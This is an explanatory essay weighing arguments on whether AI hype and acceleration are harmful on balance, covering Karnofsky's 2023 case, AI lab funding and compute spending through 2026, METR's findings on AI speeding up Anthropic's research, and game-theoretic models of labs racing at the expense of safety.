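# Are AI hype and acceleration harmful on balance? The arguments for and against

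## What does it mean to call AI hype and acceleration harmful on balance?

AI hype is publicity and expectation that draw attention to AI, whether or not the claims behind them are true. Acceleration is anything that makes a given level of AI capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often mention the two together because they suspect that publicity brings money and talent to AI developers, who then build powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Others, including some who share that worry, think attention does more good than harm. It may alert the public to the risks, help fund safety work, and bring the benefits of AI to people who need them soon.

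Most of the argument is about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies closest to building it are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. The labs do capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm. A large part of safety research is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intended. All of this work needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

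### How hype and acceleration come apart

A lab's hype can fill the newspapers for a week without anyone building AI any sooner, for instance because its investors had already decided how much to spend. Some hype may even slow AI development. Overselling is hype whose claims exceed what AI can do, and customers who feel cheated by it may spend less next time. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that he was not writing a full report on what the AI model Muse Wonder could do because he judged that it had been oversold (Mowshowitz 2026), so the model received less attention, at least from him.

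Acceleration can also happen without publicity. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI systems doing AI research probably explained most of the increase. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, concluded in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires a doubling of the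 pace that plausibly comes from automated research rather than extra compute. Although this acceleration did not depend on publicity, earlier enthusiasm among investors presumably helped to fund the laboratory.

A critic of hype has to show how much difference the hype made compared with what would have happened without it. This difference is called its counterfactual effect. If a lab unveils a striking demonstration that a rival would have unveiled a month later, the first lab has brought the excitement forward by a month, and its counterfactual effect is far smaller than a reader of the headlines would think.

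### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made a short and influential case against hype and acceleration in February 2023. It forms one part of Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay on his blog that advises the leading AI companies on how to lower the risks of what they are building. He starts from the view that the world is not ready for transformative AI and would be better off if it took longer to arrive. He gives three reasons:

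- General awareness and understanding of the main risks should grow over time.
- The work that could reduce those risks, such as alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, and security strong enough to stop theft of AI models, was at a very early stage.
- Too much money arriving too fast could produce many incautious companies racing to build transformative AI. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than one would if rivals were not doing the same.

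This led him to a rule of thumb for labs: "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He admitted the rule is awkward in practice, since labs also have to recruit staff and raise funds.

He then answered two objections. One was that it was already too late, given how much hype and investment AI was attracting in early 2023. Karnofsky replied that media cycles pass and people forget quickly, that there were many things AI still could not do, and that investment had a lot of room to rise. He was right that investment could rise much further. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026. His hope that attention might fade looks worse in hindsight, though we can't tell from this growth whether it would have been smaller if the labs had shown restraint in 2023.

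The other objection was that hype helps society to understand what is coming. Karnofsky replied that it gives people a skewed picture, for reasons he had explained in an earlier Cold Takes essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. To make a friend worry about AI, you have to persuade him that it could be very powerful, and then that building it hastily could be dangerous. The power is much easier to grasp than the danger, so he may take in only the power and try to make sure that people he likes build it first. Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, in which the question is who gets there first, and contrasts it with the "caution" frame, in which everyone could lose together. He feared that national security officials were especially prone to the competition frame. He also expected companies to train away visible AI misbehaviour without fixing its cause,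 so that public concern would fade while the problem remained. And he doubted that society could adapt to the risks as they appeared, because he expected change to become explosively fast once AI was powerful enough.

This mechanism is plausible, but Karnofsky offered little evidence for it. He wrote that he had seen the story of the friend play out in several significant cases but should not give specific examples, so readers cannot check them. The same reasoning also led him to advise AI companies against trying to get governments to pay more attention to AI. When Karnofsky (2023) reposted *What AI companies can do today to help* on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Sam Ward agreed with nearly all of it but was surprised by that advice. Ward thought the technology industry's habit of keeping government away made little sense for a technology this dangerous.

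In a footnote, Karnofsky laid out the case for faster AI development. Someone content with today's balance of power between countries might want transformative AI to arrive before the "wrong" government can take the lead. Someone else might fear a hardware overhang, in which compute builds up while AI software lags, so that a later advance can be scaled up suddenly. A related argument is that speeding up the whole field is worth it if doing so helps one particularly careful company win.

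He answered the footnote by putting the chance of transformative AI within ten years, by 2033, at 10% or more. In his view, awareness was low for an arrival that soon, and most of the protective work had barely begun. He treated this short-notice scenario as bad enough to outweigh the other considerations, but that does not refute any of the arguments for speed. Someone who gives the scenario less weight, or thinks a later arrival would be more dangerous, can accept his 10% and still disagree. He granted that helping a careful company to win was a valid consideration, and people still argue about it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, describes Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control so that it can use its lead for alignment research, and objects that the lead will probably be less than a month.

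Karnofsky's own conclusion was modest. He did not think it clear-cut that hype and acceleration are bad, but it was his best guess.

### His stake in the question

In the same essay, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. She is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, *Fortune*). His work there included the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owns about 1.8% of the company, which comes to some $6.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation. The co-founders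 have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

This interest could have pushed him either way in 2023. He was asking labs, including his wife's employer, to give up publicity that brings in customers. But if less money flows to new AI companies, the owners of existing ones have fewer competitors. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin raised the conflict of interest in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and told listeners to judge his arguments without trusting him.

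The interview also shows how his thinking had changed. He wanted slower AI progress even more than before, but he thought earlier slowdowns would have been worth less because people worried about the risk weren't doing much with the time they had. He also expected that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall, because less worried people would take over the investment and much of the talent. These views are consistent with his advice about flashy demonstrations, but they suggest that a lab's restraint would achieve less than it seemed to in 2023, though he was working at a lab by then.

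### From attention to danger

The debate depends on a chain of causes. Attention brings money and people to AI. The money buys compute, the people do capabilities research, and progress speeds up. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare before transformative AI arrives. Each step could fail. The money might have come without the attention, or it might go into products that don't advance frontier AI, and a well-funded lab may still have to wait for chips.

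Attention can also make the public and politicians concerned, which can lead to regulation or to pressure on labs to take more care. Karnofsky himself told 80,000 Hours that the more alarmed people are about AI, the more pressure there is for modest safety measures, even if sweeping regulation never comes. But political attention can speed up development too, because an official who hears that AI is powerful may fund a national effort to build it.

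Less time does not necessarily mean less preparation. Suppose the world has ten years to prepare and safety researchers make one unit of progress a year. A wave of publicity brings transformative AI forward by six months, but it also attracts enough researchers to raise yearly progress by a tenth. Total preparation rises from 10 units to 9.5 × 1.1 = 10.45, so the world is slightly better prepared despite having less time. If the same publicity had brought transformative AI forward by two years, the total would have fallen to 8.8. More generally, if publicity removes a fraction *a* of the remaining time and raises the pace of safety work by a fraction *g*, preparation increases only when (1 − *a*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1.

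These figures are invented, and the calculation overstates the benefit of publicity by treating a year of work by many people as a substitute for several years of work by a few. Some preparation does not speed up that way when more people work on it. In a later post, *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky argued that adequate information security could take years to build, and that nobody could predict when the scientific breakthroughs alignment still needs would come. Racing can also make the calculation wrong if labs know about good safety measures but skip them to save time.

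### Compared with what, and for whom?

Whether AI hype and acceleration do more harm than good depends on what you compare them with. Karnofsky, for example, thinks hype from AI companies is probably harmful, but he rejects the claim that campaigns to raise awareness of AI's dangers have done more harm than good by drawing in investment. In Cold Takes, he wrote that when he pictures a world without those campaigns, he sees perhaps more time but almost no awareness of the major risks and hardly any community working on them, which seems worse to him. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different actions with different alternatives. If a lab cancelled a product launch, the safety community would be unaffected, but without twenty years of warnings that community might not exist.

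The comparison also depends on how many developers hold back. A lab that slows down alone may just lose customers to a rival, but a rule limiting the pace of development for every developer would avoid that problem. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause backed by regulation, but he was much less sure about partial pauses that covered only some countries or some kinds of research. Someone can therefore consistently think that AI is moving too fast and that a particular company should not slow down by itself, although companies have an interest in believing this.

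The answer also depends on whose losses count. If AI would cure diseases, delaying it mostly harms people alive now, especially the old and the sick, while rushing it puts everyone at risk, including people not yet born. A commenter under *We're Not Ready* was willing to miss out on AI-created longevity treatments and die if his children would then be safe from extinction, and he guessed that most parents would say the same. He may be right about most parents, but a patient with a year to live might not agree, and the commenter cannot make the sacrifice on that patient's behalf. The size of the risk matters too. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if AI capable of this came relatively soon on something like the current path. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could care just as much about future generations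 and still think years of delay would do too much harm.

### Too powerful, or not powerful enough?

People who complain about AI hype often have one of two different complaints. Some think that AI is becoming powerful and that the excitement is making this happen too fast. Others think that its powers are exaggerated and that companies are selling something they do not have. Evidence for one complaint tends to weaken the other, since a technology that keeps falling short of its advertising is a less urgent danger. But a person can consistently hold both, because exaggerated claims can raise money that pays for real progress.

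People most often confuse the two complaints when AI executives warn about extinction. Sceptics treat these warnings as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be impressive. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called this reading demonstrably false. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but said the concerns go back decades, to well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. That history counts against the sceptics because it shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't show why any particular executive repeats it.

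A dispute from autumn 2026 shows how the same facts can support both complaints. Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI was taking over, and some readers saw the start of an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagreed, arguing that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. He pointed to software, where many teams had come close to having AI write all their code but shipped products only moderately faster, with unclear gains for users. METR's investigation, published some weeks later, examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving as well as how much work the staff had delegated. Its estimate that the pace of improvement had doubled is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation changes little, at least at Anthropic. But the estimate covers only one company and has a wide margin of error, and it does not address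 Narayanan's doubts about what ordinary users gain.

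## Does hype make AI progress faster?

Hype speeds up AI only if it attracts money that would otherwise have stayed away, if that money buys compute, and if the compute makes models more capable. Company accounts show the money in detail, and researchers have estimated how capability responds to compute, though with wide margins of error. It is much harder to know how much of the money came because of publicity, since companies that invest in AI don't record whether publicity influenced their decision.

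### Who pays for the boom?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending (money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips) at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over 2026, close to three times the 2024 total.

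They can barely cover this from their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, and they spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets, according to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Together with Oracle, they also borrowed $218 billion by selling bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

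Most of the cash comes from customers, many of whom aren't buying AI. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google earned $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter and $30.7 billion from cloud services. Google's managers are therefore moving money from an old business into a new one because of what they expect from it. They have some evidence for that expectation, since Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. But some of the customers behind this growth are AI labs spending their investors' money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes, for example, how Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

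Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they show how much of its work customers pay for. In the first nine months of 2025, it took in $2.5 billion in revenue and had an operating loss of $5.2 billion, so customers covered about a third of its operating costs. In the same months of 2026, it took in $33.2 billion and lost $1.3 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), so customers covered about 96%.

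In 2024 customers paid for a much smaller share of Anthropic's spending. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, up 1,089%, which puts 2024 at about $390 million. Anthropic lost $8.3 billion in 2024, but Hindustan Times notes that $5.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, which mostly reflected the rise in the company's own valuation. Without the charge, customers paid for roughly an eighth of Anthropic's spending, and investors paid for the rest because they expected a very small business to grow. If publicity ever moved a lot of money into AI, it probably did so in these early years, soon after ChatGPT's launch alarmed rival companies.

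By 2026 Anthropic could nearly cover its own costs, yet it raised more money than ever. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion. In November it sold shares for $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, with about $2 billion going to existing shareholders who sold their own shares. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep $104.8 billion from the two sales, bringing its total for the half-year to about $170 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, it had raised only $27.3 billion in its whole history as of December 2025.

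Anthropic has committed to spending far more than it earns. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. By the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, so the commitments equal about eleven years of sales at that rate. Customers paid for the compute Anthropic used in 2026, but paying for the compute it has ordered for later years depends on future sales.

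### Would the money have come anyway?

AI companies may attract money simply because their products sell. Investors paid less and less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, whereas they would probably have paid more and more if enthusiasm had run ahead of results. The table compares the company's valuation with its annualised revenue. The January 2025 valuation of $60 billion comes from press reports that month, and the late-2025 valuation comes from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the revenue for those two rows. Anthropic announced both figures for May 2026, and Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* gives both for November.

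| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $60 billion | $1 billion | 60 |
| Late 2025 | $350 billion | $9 billion | 39 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

Anthropic's valuation grew 25-fold over this period while its revenue grew about 80-fold, so revenue growth can explain the whole rise. The ratio of valuation to revenue fell, as it tends to when a young company grows, because less of its growth lies ahead. But at $19 for each dollar of yearly revenue, investors were still paying mostly for what might happen later.

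Hype could also be inflating sales, since a manager who reads that every competitor is using AI may buy it out of fear. But Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A company that bought AI because of hype and found it useless would be unlikely to spend more on it.

The November offering is another reason to doubt that investors simply follow favourable publicity. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that investors were worried about a possible bubble and that the public was growing uneasy about AI's risks. AI shares had recently fallen too. Head Topics nevertheless reported demand for several times the number of shares on offer. But bad publicity can still raise expectations, because an investor who reads that AI might escape human control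 also learns that some serious people think it is very powerful.

Some buyers had reasons that had little to do with publicity. One analytics firm estimated that index funds, which have to buy whatever enters the index they track, would buy about 28% of the shares on offer. Among the seven technology companies, Google and Nvidia each agreed to invest $10 billion. Both supply computing hardware or services that Anthropic needs, so part of their money is likely to come back to them as orders. Google's purchase also counted towards an earlier promise, so November's publicity can't have caused it.

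Hype may still affect investment. When a lab releases a much better model, journalists, customers and investors all notice at once, so attention and money would rise together even if neither caused the other. To separate them, a researcher could look for a burst of attention unrelated to the technology, such as a court case that put one lab in the news for weeks, and check whether that lab then raised more money than its rivals. Without a test like that, the link from publicity to investment is an inference, which is reasonable for 2023 and 2024, when labs had few sales to show investors, but weaker for 2026.

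### Money that cannot find chips

Extra money speeds up AI only if there is something to buy with it. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash, having spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the previous six months, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. That was enough for six years at the same rate, though the rate was rising quickly, and Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the next three months. Still, a company with so much unspent cash is unlikely to be short of money this year. It probably has trouble getting enough chips and electricity, or is saving to reassure suppliers about future bills.

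Microsoft had a similar problem. In October it cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. When supply is fixed, extra spending mostly raises prices or takes chips away from other buyers. This can help one lab overtake another without speeding up the whole field.

Over several years, though, money can increase the supply of chips and power. A chipmaker that expects large orders builds another factory, and a power company that expects new data centres builds another plant. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the big cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, which implies the bank thinks supply can grow. So most of hype's effect may come slowly, through construction that starts years before anyone trains a model with the resulting chips and power. But Yafah Edelman and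 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that increasing lead times would slow the growth of compute.

Labs also use a large part of their compute to answer customers' requests. This brings in revenue that can pay for later research, but it doesn't directly improve the next model. The capital spending totals include this compute, so they overstate how much the boom adds to research.

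### What does more compute achieve?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

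Their model starts from the equation *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*). Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute that goes into training, and *A* measures the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms work like extra compute, so if *A* doubles, a lab can get the same model from half as many chips. Improving *A* takes experiments, which need compute of their own. In the model, *A* eventually settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If labs also keep the split between training and experiments constant, then

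growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of research compute,

where *c* is a constant and research compute covers both uses. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, and a doubling that used to take seven months takes fourteen.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within each family are nearly the same, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose in roughly a straight line with training compute, and the slope was similar for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for models whose size didn't suit the amount of training data. They estimate that doubling training compute without changing the algorithms makes the time horizon about 37% longer.

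This is useful evidence that compute improves capability, but it comes from only two families, and the benefit seemed to level off a little among the largest models. The test also can't show that more compute for experiments helps labs find better algorithms, which the model assumes. When the researchers included human labour, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving labour out changes the result only slightly.

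They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. The delays get longer still if each increase in compute also brings a smaller benefit than the last.

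*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, had forecast a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing progress "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms making up part of the difference. The two forecasts differ mainly over whether a lab can keep improving its algorithms when it has less compute for experiments than it hoped.

If Whitfill and colleagues are right, hype matters most if it keeps compute growing year after year. If investors permanently lost faith in AI, that could delay advanced systems by years. A single wave of publicity that doesn't change the growth rate would have much less effect.

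### How many months does a burst of spending gain?

Suppose that training compute grows by a factor *G* every year, and that a wave of hype raises spending by a factor *f* and keeps it that much higher than it would have been. Labs then reach any given scale of training earlier by

ln *f* / ln *G* years,

because ordinary growth would have taken that long to multiply compute by *f*. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, doubling the spending gains ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. If hype raised spending by only a tenth, it would gain about three weeks.

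Five months is little time to prepare for transformative AI, but it matters a great deal to the labs. In late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. He called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. By the formula, a lab would need about 20% more compute to make up six weeks.

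The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Prices.** If chips are scarce, doubling the spending may buy much less than double the compute.
- **Disappointment.** If investors lose interest and spending falls back to its old path, labs will train later models no sooner than they would have without the hype.
- **Lasting changes in growth.** Hype that raises yearly growth from fourfold to fivefold has an effect that builds up. A scale of training that was five years away would arrive about eight months early.
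- **Slower growth in general.** If compute grew by only 50% a year, doubling it would gain about 20 months, because ordinary growth would take that long to catch up.

The formula measures only training scale, but capability also depends on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms are worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, although their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. If this progress would happen with or without the extra money, models improve as if compute grew 17.5-fold a year (5 × 3.5), and doubling the spending brings a given capability forward by only about three months (ln 2 / ln 17.5 years). If the money also pays for experiments that improve the algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model, the gain rises back towards five months.

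### What if AI is already speeding up its own development?

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes the role of money harder to judge. METR's most concrete evidence was that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; quoted by Mowshowitz). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

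METR was confident that training compute had not started growing any faster, so a sudden rise in spending on training can't explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 1.2. So even on METR's guess, most of the progress still comes from other things, including the steady growth of compute.

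Before the investigation, others had offered explanations based more on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, took up a sizeable part of labs' compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large jump in training compute. METR had internal data that neither writer could access, and its findings count against both explanations, at least for Anthropic.

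Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. The index also covers tasks that are easy to mark, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

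If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, publicity may matter less than it used to. A lab whose models help it find better algorithms could keep speeding up even if its investors became no more enthusiastic. But running those models also takes compute, and a richer lab can run more of them. The slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that progress depends on compute for experiments and that extra research labour, human or artificial, makes no difference, so it leaves out AI's contribution to research. Whitfill has since written notes with Tom Cunningham, published by METR in July 2026, on whether AI's improvement of AI could become self-sustaining.

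Strong feedback would not necessarily make the effect of early hype much larger. If publicity in 2023 brought every later step forward by five months, the feedback would also start five months earlier, and later milestones would still arrive about five months early.

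## Does more money make AI developers race?

Money can make AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner, if developers respond to it by taking less care. Excitement about AI could cause this by raising the value of winning, which gives each lab more reason to cut corners. It could also help new companies raise funds, which gives each lab more rivals. Researchers have modeled both effects mathematically. Most of the models that vary the number of developers find that extra rivals add to the danger. The effect of extra money is less clear, and under some assumptions richer labs are safer.

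### A race won by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

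Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

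*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

Hype could raise *n* by attracting funding for new teams. It could also raise *e*, but only if the growing rewards go mainly to the winner. If the losers' rewards grow in the same proportion, *e* and the level of safety stay the same.

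Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger depends on what teams know about each other. The table applies their formulas to a case with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Its safety level equals that lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

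Adding teams can make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. The race can also be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, if enmity is low and capability matters little.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what a rival does, and the first team to finish determines the outcome for everyone. A lab that expects to compete for years, with rivals watching, might behave differently.

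### Three labs and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule that limited the pace of all of them at once. His model covers a critical period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. In his baseline, going slower reduces the danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up.

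Two forces push the labs to hurry. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all of them, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss. With three labs, it ignores two-thirds of the damage. The labs are also competing for a commercial prize, and arriving early helps a lab win it. Gan assumes that a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are tied.

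He then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, this threshold is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later), *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the prize. Under a rule shared by all labs, no lab gains ground on another and all of the damage counts, so the threshold is *r*, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore wants 33 times as much safety in return for a month's wait.

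| Situation | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

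The 18 months and the 75% in the second row are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities research, and chose *κ* to produce that share. He then calculated how the same labs would behave under other arrangements if those starting figures were right.

The common rule in the fourth row comes close to a halt. The labs still finish in under six years because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. The rule is best only for the labs' combined profits. Gan doesn't count what patients or workers would lose by waiting, or the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone outside the labs, so a government can't use the 69-month figure to decide how slow AI development should be.

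### How much depends on the assumed danger?

The gap between racing and cooperating shrinks if the race is less dangerous. When Gan assumes an initial 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab's threshold for accepting delay falls from 33 times the threshold under the common rule to about 7 times.

The prize also explains less of the gap. If Gan removes only the contest for the prize, the gap shrinks by 91% in the high-danger case and 69% in the low-danger case. But if he first makes each lab count all the damage its own research could do, removing the contest closes only another 39% and 20% of the original gap, respectively. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the damage responds more strongly to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts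 for 65% of the gap in the high-danger case and 44% in the low-danger case.

If the danger is below about 11.8%, the model can't explain why labs race for the prize. Labs would then spend more than half their compute on capabilities research even without a contest, because they want their profits sooner and ignore the harm to others. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe below that threshold, at 5 to 10%. He argues that his figure should be higher than theirs, since it assumes that labs go through the critical period at full speed. Still, the headline comparison should carry little weight for a reader who thinks even a full-speed race has only a 5% chance of ending badly.

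The calibration also fails if the critical period lasts less than about 13 months, and the labs don't become careful. If Gan leaves the advantage of a head start unchanged, the labs spend 95% of their compute on capabilities research.

### More money without more rivals

A boom usually brings more money and more companies at the same time, so it is hard to tell from history which of them causes the harm. A theoretical model can vary one while holding the other constant.

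In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the industry faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed.

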